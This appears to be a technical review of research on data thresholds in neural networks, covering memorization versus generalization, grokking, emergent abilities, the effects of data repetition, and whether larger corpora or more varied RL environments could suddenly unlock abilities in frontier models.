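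In their regression experiment, networks trained on up to 128 tasks ended up memorizing, though those trained on 16 to 128 tasks first approached ridge regression. Networks trained on 362 or more tasks approached ridge regression and stayed there. The estimated complexity of the memorizing networks rose with the number of tasks, as the explanation requires, but leveled off above 32 tasks, perhaps because those networks memorized imperfectly.

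The formula also implies that memorizing is always favored eventually, but the networks trained on 362 or more tasks did not end up memorizing. Carroll and colleagues leave open whether these networks lacked capacity or needed more training, or whether gradient descent differs from Bayesian inference in this respect.

The slope of the boundary differs between experiments. In the urn problem, *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* reports that the time until memorizing takes over grows faster than linearly with the number of tasks. In Gibson and colleagues' Markov chain experiment, this time appears to become infinite near a capacity limit. For diffusion models, the time until copying begins is proportional to the number of training images.

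In grokking, the order is reversed. The network memorizes first, and more data makes the general solution arrive sooner. Carroll and colleagues note that their tradeoff doesn't cover this case, because the network moves to a simpler solution. In both cases, the solution that is faster to learn comes first, and the one that training favors in the long run comes last. Training favors memorizing in regression because it has lower loss, but in modular addition weight decay favors the general solution.

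### When the general method appears

The left edge of the generalizing region is also a boundary, and for Markov chains it is vertical because the number of chains doesn't affect when the induction head forms. According to Gibson and colleagues' theory, weak statistical regularities in the sequences cause the head to form. If the network predicts only the last symbol of each sequence, the time until the head forms grows roughly as *N*/ln *N*, where *N* is the sequence length. Doubling the length from 256 to 512 symbols makes that time about 1.8 times as long.

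Mixing different kinds of task moves this edge to the left. In *Task Diversity Shortens the In-Context Learning Plateau*, Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on every combination of six kinds of function, each with ten inputs. The table gives, for three of these kinds, the average number of steps before the loss left its plateau. In sparse parity, the answer is the product of two hidden inputs, each of which is +1 or −1.

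| Kinds of function trained together | Linear regression | Quadratic regression | Sparse parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35,600 | 17,100 | Over 1,000,000 |
| 2 | 13,800 | 9,900 | 26,500 |
| 3 | 4,800 | 5,100 | 6,600 |
| 6 | 1,900 | 2,400 | 2,300 |

The batch size stayed the same, so with six kinds of function, only a sixth of each batch was linear regression. The network therefore left the plateau after about 1/112 as many linear regression examples as when it trained on linear regression alone.

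During the plateau, the network already recognizes which kind of function it faces, but it makes the best prediction it can without using the examples in the prompt. Like Kwon and colleagues, Kim and colleagues attribute the speedup to structure that the tasks share. In one exception, adding these functions to a task based on random automata shortened the plateau for the functions but not for that task.

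A change in how long learning takes can also look like a data threshold. If every run had stopped at 10,000 steps, models trained on two kinds of function would typically have failed to learn linear regression and those trained on three would have succeeded, even though the plateau shortens with each added kind.

### How large a network must be to grok

What a network learns depends on its size as well as on the data and training time. In Song and Ye's experiment on division modulo a prime *p*, networks of many widths were trained on half of the division table. The smallest learned neither the training half nor the held-out half. Somewhat larger networks improved on both halves at the same time, and only still larger ones grokked, improving on the held-out half after a delay.

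Song and Ye explain this by comparing the time a network takes to generalize with the time it takes to memorize equally much random information. Both get shorter as networks grow, but at first the memorizing time shrinks faster. For primes from 97 to 139, they fitted

generalizing time = 8.02 × 10⁸ × *p*^(−0.452) × *P*^(−1.11)

memorizing time = 2.94 × *e*^(15.5*f*)

where *P* is the number of weights and *f* is the fraction of the network's capacity that the training data would fill. (This is a separate fit from the formula for memorizing time given earlier.) For *p* = 113, the formulas give these times.

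| Weights | Memorizing time (epochs) | Generalizing time (epochs) | Faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150,000 | 880 | 170 | Generalizing |
| 200,000 | 210 | 120 | Generalizing |
| 300,000 | 51 | 79 | Memorizing |
| 1,000,000 | 7 | 21 | Memorizing |

The two times cross at about 240,000 weights, although by Song and Ye's estimate of capacity, about 55,000 weights would be enough to store the training data. Actual networks began to grok at somewhat smaller sizes than such crossings predict.

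The formulas cross again at about 5 million weights, because the formula for memorizing never falls below 2.94 epochs. The range of sizes between the two crossings narrows as *p* increases, which also makes the dataset larger. The range vanishes at about *p* = 168, so the formulas predict that no network will grok consistently above that value. The experiments followed this trend, but the boundary was higher than predicted. Some tested sizes still grokked with all ten seeds at *p* = 173, 181 and 191, and none did at 193, 197 or 199.

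### Does a larger network memorize or generalize more easily?

Larger networks memorized more readily in several of the experiments on in-context learning. When Park and colleagues made their transformer four times as wide, it needed 1,024 Markov chains instead of 64 before the pair-generalizing strategy appeared. They saw no reason a wider network couldn't carry out that strategy, so they concluded that the wider network memorizes faster. In other experiments, size helped networks generalize. Only large enough transformers learned to label scrambled digits from the prompt, and a deeper network needed fewer levels of CoinRun to generalize.

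Song and Ye's results show that, on the same task, whether a larger network seems to help depends on which sizes an experimenter compares. Going from a very small network to a medium one makes generalizing possible, but going from medium to large makes the network memorize first.

The 2023 experiments on handwritten characters are harder to reconcile with this. Wider networks kept in-context learning for longer, while depth had no consistent effect. Yet extra width helped when only remembering could solve the task, and made no consistent difference when only copying could. Singh and colleagues suggest that the two solutions compete for space in the network, and that a wider one has room for both.

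### Within one network or between networks

The same competition between solutions can produce a transition as the data, training time or model size varies, but the transition may be sharper for one of these than for another. In the Markov chain experiments, the general method appears abruptly during training and fades slowly. At a fixed training step, however, the error on new chains drops steeply as the number of training chains increases.

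Training longer brings the network closer to minimizing the same loss function, while adding training tasks changes which predictor has the lowest loss. Adding weights changes which predictors the network can represent and how quickly it learns them.

A transition over training time happens within one network, so researchers can find which part changed. In their 2025 follow-up, Singh and colleagues combined layers from different checkpoints of the same run and traced the loss of in-context learning to the first layer. Layers can't be swapped this way between networks of different widths, and solutions may be arranged differently in networks trained on different data.

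Transitions over data and model size are found by comparing separately trained networks, so they don't show what would happen to one network if its data changed partway through training. In the ungrokking experiments, networks that had already generalized kept a given accuracy with fewer training pairs than a network starting from random weights needed to reach it. The amount of data below which a network loses an ability can therefore be smaller than the amount it needs to learn that ability.

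## How can a data effect be told apart from training time and compute?

A single comparison can't separate the effect of data from the effects of training time and compute, because giving a network more distinct examples always changes something else about its training, such as how often it sees each example or how long it trains. A data effect is convincing when it appears in several comparisons that each change a different one of these other factors. Few published thresholds have met this standard.

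### Why everything can't be equal

There are two ways to count the examples a network processes during training, and they have to agree:

examples processed = distinct examples × passes = steps × batch size

Compute is roughly proportional to the number of examples processed times the number of weights. The table starts from a network trained on 1,000 examples and shows four ways to train a network on 10,000. Network size and compute are given relative to the first row.

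| Comparison | Distinct examples | Passes | Batch size | Steps | Network size | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1,000 | 100 | 50 | 2,000 | 1 | 1 |
| Equal steps | 10,000 | 10 | 50 | 2,000 | 1 | 1 |
| Equal passes | 10,000 | 100 | 50 | 20,000 | 1 | 10 |
| Equal passes and steps | 10,000 | 100 | 500 | 2,000 | 1 | 10 |
| Equal passes and compute | 10,000 | 100 | 50 | 20,000 | 0.1 | 1 |

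In the regression experiment every sequence is new, so there is only one pass, and the amount of data is measured by the number of tasks instead of the number of distinct examples. The main network saw 500,000 × 256 = 128 million sequences, which is 4 million per task with 32 tasks but only about 7,800 per task with 16,384. Increasing the number of tasks from 32 to 16,384 therefore also cuts the training on each task by a factor of 512. When a single network receives new data at every step, as in the percolation experiment, the effect of more data can't be told apart from the effect of longer training.

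### Four designs

Most experiments train every network for the same number of steps, so networks given fewer distinct examples see each one more often. In *Emergent properties with repeated examples*, Charton and Kempe (2024) trained transformers to compute the product, modulo 67, of two integers up to a million. Every network in this table processed 600 million examples.

| Distinct examples | Average passes | Mean accuracy | Runs reaching 99% |
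|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 60 | 4.4% | 0 of 5 |
| 25 million | 24 | 40.4% | 6 of 25 |
| 50 million | 12 | 59.5% | 7 of 25 |
| 100 million | 6 | 5.4% | 0 of 30 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 3.0% | 0 of 30 |

Networks trained on 100 million distinct examples failed at the original training budget because they saw too little repetition, not because there were too many examples to learn from. When Charton and Kempe extended training to 2 billion examples, counting repeats, 5 of 19 such networks reached 99%. They also kept the original budget and the same 100 million examples, but drew half of the training from a random 10 million of them, so that the network saw each of those about 30 times. Then 54% of runs reached 99%.

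The best dataset size also depends on when training stops. On another task from the same study, finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers, networks with 1 or 5 million distinct examples were ahead after processing 30 million examples, counting repeats. From 450 million onward, networks with 25 million distinct examples were ahead. The Procgen results may also depend on when training stopped, since every agent had the same budget of game steps.

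When the number of passes over the data is fixed, a larger dataset also means more training updates. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-0.5B for two passes over each mixture of news and multiple-choice questions. Raising the share of questions from 5% to 10% therefore gave the model both more distinct questions and more practice at the answer format, which was most of what the successful runs learned. Longer training at 5% might have had the same effect. Qwen2.5-1.5B learned the format from a much lower share of questions, but it was trained for five passes instead of two, so its larger size may not be the only reason.

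Training every network to convergence avoids a fixed stopping point, but networks with larger datasets may then get more steps and compute. Varma and colleagues used this design to support their claim that weight decay hardly affects the critical dataset size in ungrokking. However, it is hard to tell when a network has converged. One of their grokking runs stayed at 55% accuracy for 10 million epochs before it rose to 100%. Training accuracy is an even less reliable sign of convergence. Zhao and colleagues trained transformers to convergence on sums of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40. One-layer networks were perfect on the training lengths but failed on longer sums, and for many of the deeper networks the outcome depended on the random seed.

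For a network of fixed size, equal compute is the same as equal steps if the batch size doesn't change. It becomes a separate design when network size varies too. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, compared language models trained on repeated text with models of the same size trained on equally much fresh text. The extra loss from repetition, in bits per byte of text, was about

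0.0203 × *z*^1.07, with *z* = (passes − 1) × weights / distinct tokens

Training with four passes over a billion tokens carries a loss penalty of about 0.006 bits per byte for a model with 100 million weights and about 0.018 for one with 300 million. If the larger model gets three times as much distinct text, its penalty falls to 0.006.

Whether larger models tolerate less repetition depends on whether the amount of distinct text is fixed or grows with the model, which resolves an apparent disagreement on the question. When Chai and Xiong gave every model the same billion tokens, the best number of passes over the data fell from about 15 for 127 million weights to about 4 for 2 billion. When they increased the distinct text in proportion to model size, the best number stayed near 4 on general web text. Researchers who make claims about size and repetition therefore need to say whether they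 held the distinct text fixed or increased it with model size.

Matching all the counts is still not enough, because the timing of repeats and the kind of text also matter. Chai and Xiong kept the model, the text and the number of passes the same, but repeated each chunk of text several times in a row instead of once per pass. This raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte, many times the increases above. *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (2026), which also used a fixed token budget, reports that the harm from replacing fresh text with repeats differs between domains.

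### More tasks or less data per task?

Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, tried to separate the effect of the number of tasks from that of the data per task. They trained transformers on Markov chains over six symbols. Three main chains supplied 90% of the sequences, and up to 1,024 minor chains shared the other 10%, so adding minor chains left less data for each one. In a second set of runs, each minor chain kept the share it had when there were 64 minor chains.

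The table gives the logarithm of the ratio of the network's distance from the memorizing predictor to its distance from the generalizing one. Negative values mean the network is closer to the memorizing predictor.

| Minor chains | Minor chains share 10% | Constant share per minor chain |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | −4.15 | −1.28 |
| 16 | −2.99 | −1.63 |
| 64 | −1.45 | −1.45 |
| 256 | +0.90 | −0.56 |
| 1,024 | +2.99 | Not possible |

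When each minor chain kept a constant share of the data, the transition did not occur with up to 256 minor chains. Yan and colleagues conclude that the transition results from having less data per task, not from having more tasks. Widening the network from 32 to 512 moved the transition from about 32 minor chains to about 390.

The evidence that data per task matters is good, but the evidence that the number of tasks doesn't matter is weaker. With 1,024 minor chains, keeping each chain's share constant would take more than 100% of the data. Yan and colleagues instead gave the minor chains 80% in total, half the constant share for each, and the network made the transition, with a score of +1.75. Each minor chain had as much data as it would if 128 of them shared 10%. But they estimate that when minor chains share 10%, the transition comes at about 147 chains, so a network trained with 128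 would still be memorizing. Either the number of minor chains matters, or their much larger total share does.

The regression experiment also tests whether data per task alone sets the threshold. If it did, doubling the total training should double the number of tasks at the threshold. Raventós and colleagues saw no such shift when they doubled the steps or the batch size. They also saw none when they gave their small network eight times as much training, which on that hypothesis should have moved its threshold from about 2,900 tasks to about 23,000. They then varied the steps and batch size while keeping the total number of sequences fixed, from 250,000 steps with batches of 512 to a million steps with batches of 128. The results at each number of tasks were the same across these settings, so in this range they depended on the total number of sequences.

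The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different quantities. Yan and colleagues' transition is the point where a network with a given amount of training is equally close to both predictors. The regression threshold is the number of tasks above which more training no longer favors memorization. Below that threshold, the two experiments agree, and Yan and colleagues' networks may never have had enough tasks to exceed it.

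### Other ways to get a false threshold

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that strict grading is the main reason some abilities seem to appear suddenly as language models grow. More than 92% of the claimed cases in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, used one of two all-or-nothing scores, which required either choosing the right option or matching the target text exactly. GPT-3 models seemed to learn four-digit addition abruptly when an answer counted only if every digit was right. The same answers improved smoothly when Schaeffer and colleagues counted the wrong digits instead.

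A small test set has a similar effect. A model that answers one question in 1,000 correctly has a 90% chance of scoring zero on a test of 100 questions, so it will probably appear to have no ability. Schaeffer and colleagues used more test questions and found that even the smallest GPT-3 models did better than chance at arithmetic.

The replies show that scoring doesn't explain every jump. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports that results on two multiple-choice tests improve abruptly once a model's pretraining loss falls below a certain value, even with continuous scores. But that threshold is in loss, which falls slowly as data grow. If loss is proportional to the amount of data raised to the power −0.05, reducing it by 5% takes nearly three times as much data. A continuous score can even reveal clusters that accuracy hides. Zhao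 and colleagues found that runs that all scored near 0% on the multiple-choice questions still formed separate groups by loss. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) accepts the criticism of all-or-nothing scores but still reports discontinuous changes in internal measures.

*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes a re-analysis of thousands of public models that found no sharp transition on any of twelve benchmarks. However, pooling models that differ in many ways could blur a threshold that exists within each family. The regression threshold is not open to the criticism that a discontinuous metric created it, because Raventós and colleagues measured continuous distances between predictions.

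A logarithmic axis can make steady progress look like a threshold. Suppose accuracy is 1 − *e*^(−*n*/1000) after *n* examples. On an ordinary axis, this curve is steepest at the start and then levels off. On a logarithmic axis from one to a million, it stays nearly flat up to about 100 examples and then climbs from 10% to 90% in less than a quarter of the axis's length.

Learning rate decay can also stop a network partway through a change. In the main regression runs, the learning rate rose for the first half of training and fell to zero over the second half, so the last tenth of the steps contributed only 2% of the summed learning rate. A slow switch to memorizing might not finish under this schedule, and Raventós and colleagues mention the decay as a caveat. A long run stopped early can't replace a short run with its own schedule, because Chai and Xiong found that comparing intermediate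 checkpoints can give the wrong ranking of training choices.

Averaging over seeds adds another distortion. In the multiplication experiment with 50 million distinct examples, mean accuracy was 59.5%, but almost no individual network was near that figure. Seven of the 25 runs reached 99%, and another 15 reached at least 50% but not 99%. Accuracy on this task rises in sudden jumps, with a long plateau at 51%, so most of those 15 were probably one jump short of 99% when training stopped.

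### An experiment that could settle a disputed case

Changing one term of the identity at a time could settle Yan and colleagues' question. After 30,000 steps, their network was memorizing with 64 minor chains and generalizing with 1,024. Three more runs with 1,024 minor chains, kept at 10% of the data, would separate the possible causes. Each run would give every minor chain 16 times as much training, to make up for having 16 times as many chains.

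| Steps | Batch size | Sequences | If the network memorizes the chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 480,000 | Unchanged | All new | More data and more steps are enough together |
| 30,000 | 16 times as large | All new | More data is enough without more steps |
| 480,000 | Unchanged | Those of the original run, 16 times each | More steps are enough without new data |

The test should use new sequences from the training chains, because a network in the third run could memorize the sequences it was trained on. Each run needs its own learning-rate schedule and at least ten seeds, with each seed's results plotted separately on a continuous score. Training on 64 chains under the same three conditions would show the effect of the extra training alone.

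If none of the three runs memorized, the next step would be to repeat them with a wider network. If the wider network memorized, the likely explanation would be that the original network had too little capacity or memorized too slowly, and training it even longer could help separate the two. If the wider network also kept generalizing, the number of tasks itself would become a much more plausible cause.

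## Could a growing pretraining corpus suddenly unlock an ability in a frontier model?

A growing corpus could suddenly unlock a narrow ability that depends on something rare in the training text. But more text of the same kind probably won't suddenly give a frontier model a broad new ability, because text corpora already contain far more variety than small networks needed in experiments. A jump is more plausible when developers change the mix of data or train agents in more kinds of environment.

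### Abilities that seemed to appear suddenly

Wei and others popularized the idea in 2022. *Emergence* (2025) quotes their definition of an emergent ability as one that is "not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". Size here combines computation, the number of parameters (weights) and the amount of training data, so an emergent ability in this sense isn't evidence of a data threshold. The examples Wei and others gave include multi-digit arithmetic, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian, according to *Scaling Trends for Multi-Hop Contextual Reasoning in Mid-Scale Language Models* (2026). The same paper cites a 2022 warning by Ganguli and others that dangerous abilities might appear suddenly as developers scale up.

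Strict grading explains many of these jumps. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) describes another explanation, that larger models get predictably better at using examples in the prompt and at following instructions once trained to do so. But individual abilities are still hard to forecast. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier finding that as few as 39% of tasks scale reliably.

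One early jump seems to be real. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an analysis of 34 transformers in which every model with more than one layer abruptly got better at in-context learning after about 2.5 to 5 billion training tokens. A model that trains on 33 trillion tokens passes that point in the first 0.015% of its training. The jump also happened over the course of training, so it doesn't show that a larger corpus was necessary.

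### A threshold in the number of instructions

*Only-IF* (Zhang, Wang and Charton, 2024) describes the experiment that comes closest to showing a data threshold for a useful ability. A small transformer received a string of letters and an instruction to replace one part of the string with other letters. For example, replacing "iss" with "art" in "mississippi" gives "martissippi". The training set always had a million examples, but the number of different instructions in it varied.

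Networks trained on more than 1,000 instructions could apply new ones, but those trained on fewer than 300 could not, even though they saw each training instruction over 3,000 times. Networks trained on 500 or fewer instructions that all involved very regular patterns, such as repeated letters, never succeeded on instructions with less regular patterns.

Some tasks appear in text far more often than others, so Zhang and colleagues also made some instructions much more common in training. With 1,000 instructions, a strong skew sharply reduced accuracy on new instructions, because the rare ones hardly appeared in training. With 10,000 or more, the skew did little harm. A corpus can therefore contain more tasks than a network effectively learns from.

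Studies of already pretrained language models report that more varied fine-tuning data improves performance, but they don't report a sharp threshold. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B, a model with 7 billion weights, on 50,000 algebra examples, and it did better on new rules when the examples covered more rules. *From Symbolic Tasks to Code Generation* (2024) reports better code generation when the training instructions extend beyond code. Pretraining may already have taught these models to follow instructions in general.

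### How many small thresholds make a smooth curve

Language models could gain abilities suddenly even though their loss falls smoothly as they grow. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) explain why in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*. They suppose that predicting text requires a great many separate skills, which they call quanta, and that a network either has a skill or lacks it. The network learns a skill once the training set contains enough examples that use it, so it learns common skills first.

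Suppose that a network needs 100 examples to learn a skill, and that a share 0.61/*k*² of all examples use skill number *k*. (These shares add up to 1.) Each skill the network lacks adds 1 bit of loss on the examples that use it, so the average loss in bits is the sum of the missing skills' shares.

| Training examples | Skills learned | Average loss (bits) | Drop in average loss from the latest skill |
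|---|---|---|---|
| 165 | 1 | 0.39 | 61% |
| 16,500 | 10 | 0.058 | 10% |
| 1.65 million | 100 | 0.0060 | 1% |
| 165 million | 1,000 | 0.00061 | 0.1% |

The average loss follows a power law, falling about tenfold for every hundredfold increase in data. But the loss on examples that use skill 100 drops from 1 bit to zero at 1.65 million examples, when the average falls by only 1%. In general, if a skill's frequency is proportional to *k*^(−(*α*+1)), the part of the loss that more data can remove is proportional to

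*D*^(−*α*/(*α*+1))

where *D* is the number of training examples. In the table, *α* is 1.

Michaud and colleagues saw this pattern in a network that had to learn 500 small tasks, some much rarer than others. They kept the network's size fixed and trained it on between 10,000 and 5 million examples. The network learned each task only above a certain amount of data, while its average loss followed a power law.

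A smooth loss curve is therefore weak evidence against sudden abilities, because it mainly rules out jumps in abilities that affect a large part of all text.

Real language models fit the theory only partly. Michaud and colleagues examined models with 19 million to 6.4 billion weights and found some tokens on which the loss dropped at one model size. On most tokens, the loss fell at several sizes, which they attribute to those predictions depending on several skills. They varied model size, not the amount of data. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) also points out that the theory usually underestimates how quickly loss falls during training.

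If the theory is roughly right, doubling a corpus teaches a model the remaining skills that appear at least half as often as the rarest one it already has. There may be many of these skills, but each is rare in text. A broad ability that depends on many of them would improve gradually as the model learns them. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) adds that, in this theory, repeated passes over the same corpus don't create new rare skills.

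### Large corpora with thin slices

Pretraining corpora probably contain far more distinct tasks than networks needed in small experiments. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on an open-weight model from the company Reflection, describes 97 billion web documents before filtering. If only one document in a million contained a distinct task, there would still be 97,000 tasks. The string-replacement networks needed at most 1,000 instructions, and the main regression network at most 32,768 tasks. The comparison is loose because these thresholds vary with the problem and the network.

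Particular subjects can still be scarce in a large corpus. Gu and colleagues report that less than 0.1% of the training tokens of OLMo 2, an open model family, came from Wikipedia. They found that models learned invented biographies only when the biographies made up at least a certain share of the training data, and they saw the same kind of transition in models with up to 6.9 billion weights. They also saw it for a mathematical skill. In a collection of mathematical web pages, they replaced every document containing the word "slope" with worked examples of finding the slope between two points, then mixed the collection with general web text. A model with 70 million weights learned to calculate slopes only when the collection's share of the mixture passed a threshold.

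This is the best direct evidence that changing the data can produce a jump in a language model of fixed size. But the threshold depended on the share, and adding text in the same proportions leaves every share unchanged. A larger model could also cross the threshold without any change to the data, so when a new, larger model trained on a bigger corpus gains an ability, the cause may be the model's size.

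The contents of corpora have mattered for progress. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on combinations of public corpora and model designs from 2019 to 2025. At a budget of 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations, better data increased compute efficiency 12-fold, while better model designs increased it 3.7-fold. However, the tests were fairly easy, and an efficiency gain doesn't show whether any ability appeared suddenly.

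### Forecasting an ability before it appears

Some apparent jumps are predictable with a better test. A model that gets every question wrong gives no hint of how close it is to succeeding. Van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, therefore made a test easier by giving models part of the solution. Leaving out a floor and a ceiling, their formula is

accuracy = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*z*)), with *z* = *β*₁*C* + *β*₂*H* + *β*₃

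*C* is the base-10 logarithm of training compute, and *H* is the amount of help, with *H* = 0 for the original test. The three *β*s are fitted constants. If *β*₂ were 6 times *β*₁, showing a model half of the solution (*H* = 0.5) would help as much as a thousandfold increase in compute. The scores of small models with help then indicate how a large model will do without it.

The researchers tried this on Delphi, a series of models trained in the same way at different scales, using GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. Without help, the models scored close to zero until training compute reached about 10²² operations. When the models could see half the words of the solution, every model trained with more than 9 × 10¹⁸ operations scored over 7%. The best forecast used a third kind of help, in which a stronger model that had the solution influenced each word of the answer. Based on models trained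 with at most 10²⁰ operations, this forecast came within 3 percentage points of the 25.9% accuracy of a model trained with 10²³ operations. The standard method's forecast was 13 points too low.

This is a strong reason to doubt that sudden abilities are inherently unpredictable. However, the method needs a test with known solutions, so it can't predict an ability that nobody has thought to test. It also doesn't show what happens when the data change. Lourie and colleagues cite evidence that models trained on the same data to the same pretraining loss have the same abilities, even if their sizes and designs differ. Changing the corpus breaks this link between loss and ability. Gu and colleagues also warn that a small model's failure on a narrow subject may be a poor predictor of a larger model's performance.

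Chance can also make an ability appear suddenly. Zhao and colleagues trained transformers of different sizes on addition and easily found some random seeds for which accuracy rose smoothly with size and others for which it jumped.

### Why the question is hard to test

Researchers have no agreed way to count the tasks in ordinary text. Addition could count as one task, or adding two-digit numbers and adding three-digit numbers could count as two. Raventós and colleagues could count their regression tasks because they had generated them. Michaud and colleagues tried to find skills in a language model by grouping tokens that pushed its weights in similar directions during training. The frequencies of these skills roughly followed a power law, as their theory predicts, but they call the result tentative.

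Data, parameters and compute also grow together. The largest Delphi model has 56 times as many parameters as the smallest and used about 33,000 times as much compute. Since compute is roughly proportional to parameters times training tokens, the largest model must have trained on about 600 times as many tokens.

Comparing Reflection's test models for Beam doesn't isolate the effect of more data either, because they all trained on the same number of tokens per active weight (one that the model uses for a given token). The company also shrank each data source for the smaller models, so that they repeated it about as often as the final model would. These choices make the small models better predictors of the large one, and Beam's loss matched the forecast.

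### How the training data are changing

Training corpora grew quickly until about 2025. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that language datasets have grown 3.7-fold per year. The table combines Epoch AI's figures for the first three models with figures from *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), *Motif 3* (2026) and the Beam report.

| Model | Year | Training tokens (trillions) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 0.37 |
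| Llama 3 70B | 2024 | 15 |
| Qwen3 | 2025 | 36 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2026 | 33 |
| Motif 3 | 2026 | 12.5 |
| Beam | 2026 | 23.8 |

None of the three models from 2026 trained on more text than Qwen3. The leading closed models may have, but their developers rarely publish the size of their training data. Epoch AI also lists OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b at 150 trillion tokens, far more than any other model on its list.

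Token counts also include repeats. Beam's 23.8 trillion training tokens came from 13.7 trillion distinct ones, and the model was trained on its code data 2.3 times on average. Different models also share much of their training text. About 70% of Motif 3's corpus came from collections that NVIDIA released.

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Will we run out of data?* that the usable stock of public human-written text is about 300 trillion tokens, after adjusting for quality and repetition, with a 90% confidence interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They expected developers to use all of it between 2026 and 2032 if trends continued. A corpus of 33 trillion tokens growing 3.7-fold per year would reach 300 trillion in about 20 months. Some languages have much less text. Stan (2026) reports in *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* that Chinese makes up only 1.3% of web content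 and that Beijing plans to build national AI datasets by 2028.

*Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) notes that model-generated synthetic data is one alternative to repeating scarce text. Developers could also use it to deliberately push a subject over a threshold. When Gu and colleagues added more compact rewrites of biographies to the training data, each fact appeared more often within the same share of tokens, and models memorized significantly more biographies.

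### Which axis is growing fastest?

According to published figures, compute is growing faster than text. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold per year since 2020. According to its *Data Insights*, compute spending was growing fourfold per year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI as of November 2026.

Reinforcement learning now uses a large part of that compute. Reflection pretrained Beam on 6,144 processors in under four weeks, then used about 10,500 processors of the same type for four weeks of reinforcement learning. The model made over 100 million attempts at tasks, and its abilities kept improving with no sign of a plateau.

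In *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) predict that this kind of training, done in thousands of diverse environments, will produce agents that quickly adapt to entirely new tasks. They argue by analogy with GPT-3, which could do many tasks from a few examples because it had trained on so much varied text. They estimate that the 600,000 mathematics problems used to train the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 amount to about six years of human work, and that matching the compute of frontier pretraining would require around 10,000 years' worth of tasks. Their company builds such environments, so they have a commercial interest in the prediction, and they offer no experiment that shows a threshold.

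The experiments so far show that variety helps, but they are small.

- *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation* (2026) compared 25,000 real programming problems with 20,000 synthetic ones from four environments. The synthetic problems led to better results on mathematics tests, which were outside the training domain.
- *EnvHarness* (2026) gave a model written skills drawn from up to 300 software environments. Environments designed around what the model could not yet do helped more than the same number of ordinary ones.
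- *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes a further kind of variety, in the software through which an agent acts.

Nobody publishes a count of environments over time, so it isn't clear whether their number is growing faster than compute. The largest set described here, from Zeng and colleagues, has 400. That is within the range of 300 to 1,000 instructions at which the string-replacement networks began to handle new ones, whereas text corpora are probably far beyond that range. An environment is not equivalent to an instruction, and Zeng and colleagues' models improved at every step from 1 to 256 environments. Still, if adding variety does cause a sudden change in frontier models, it is more likely to happen in agent training than in training on ordinary text.
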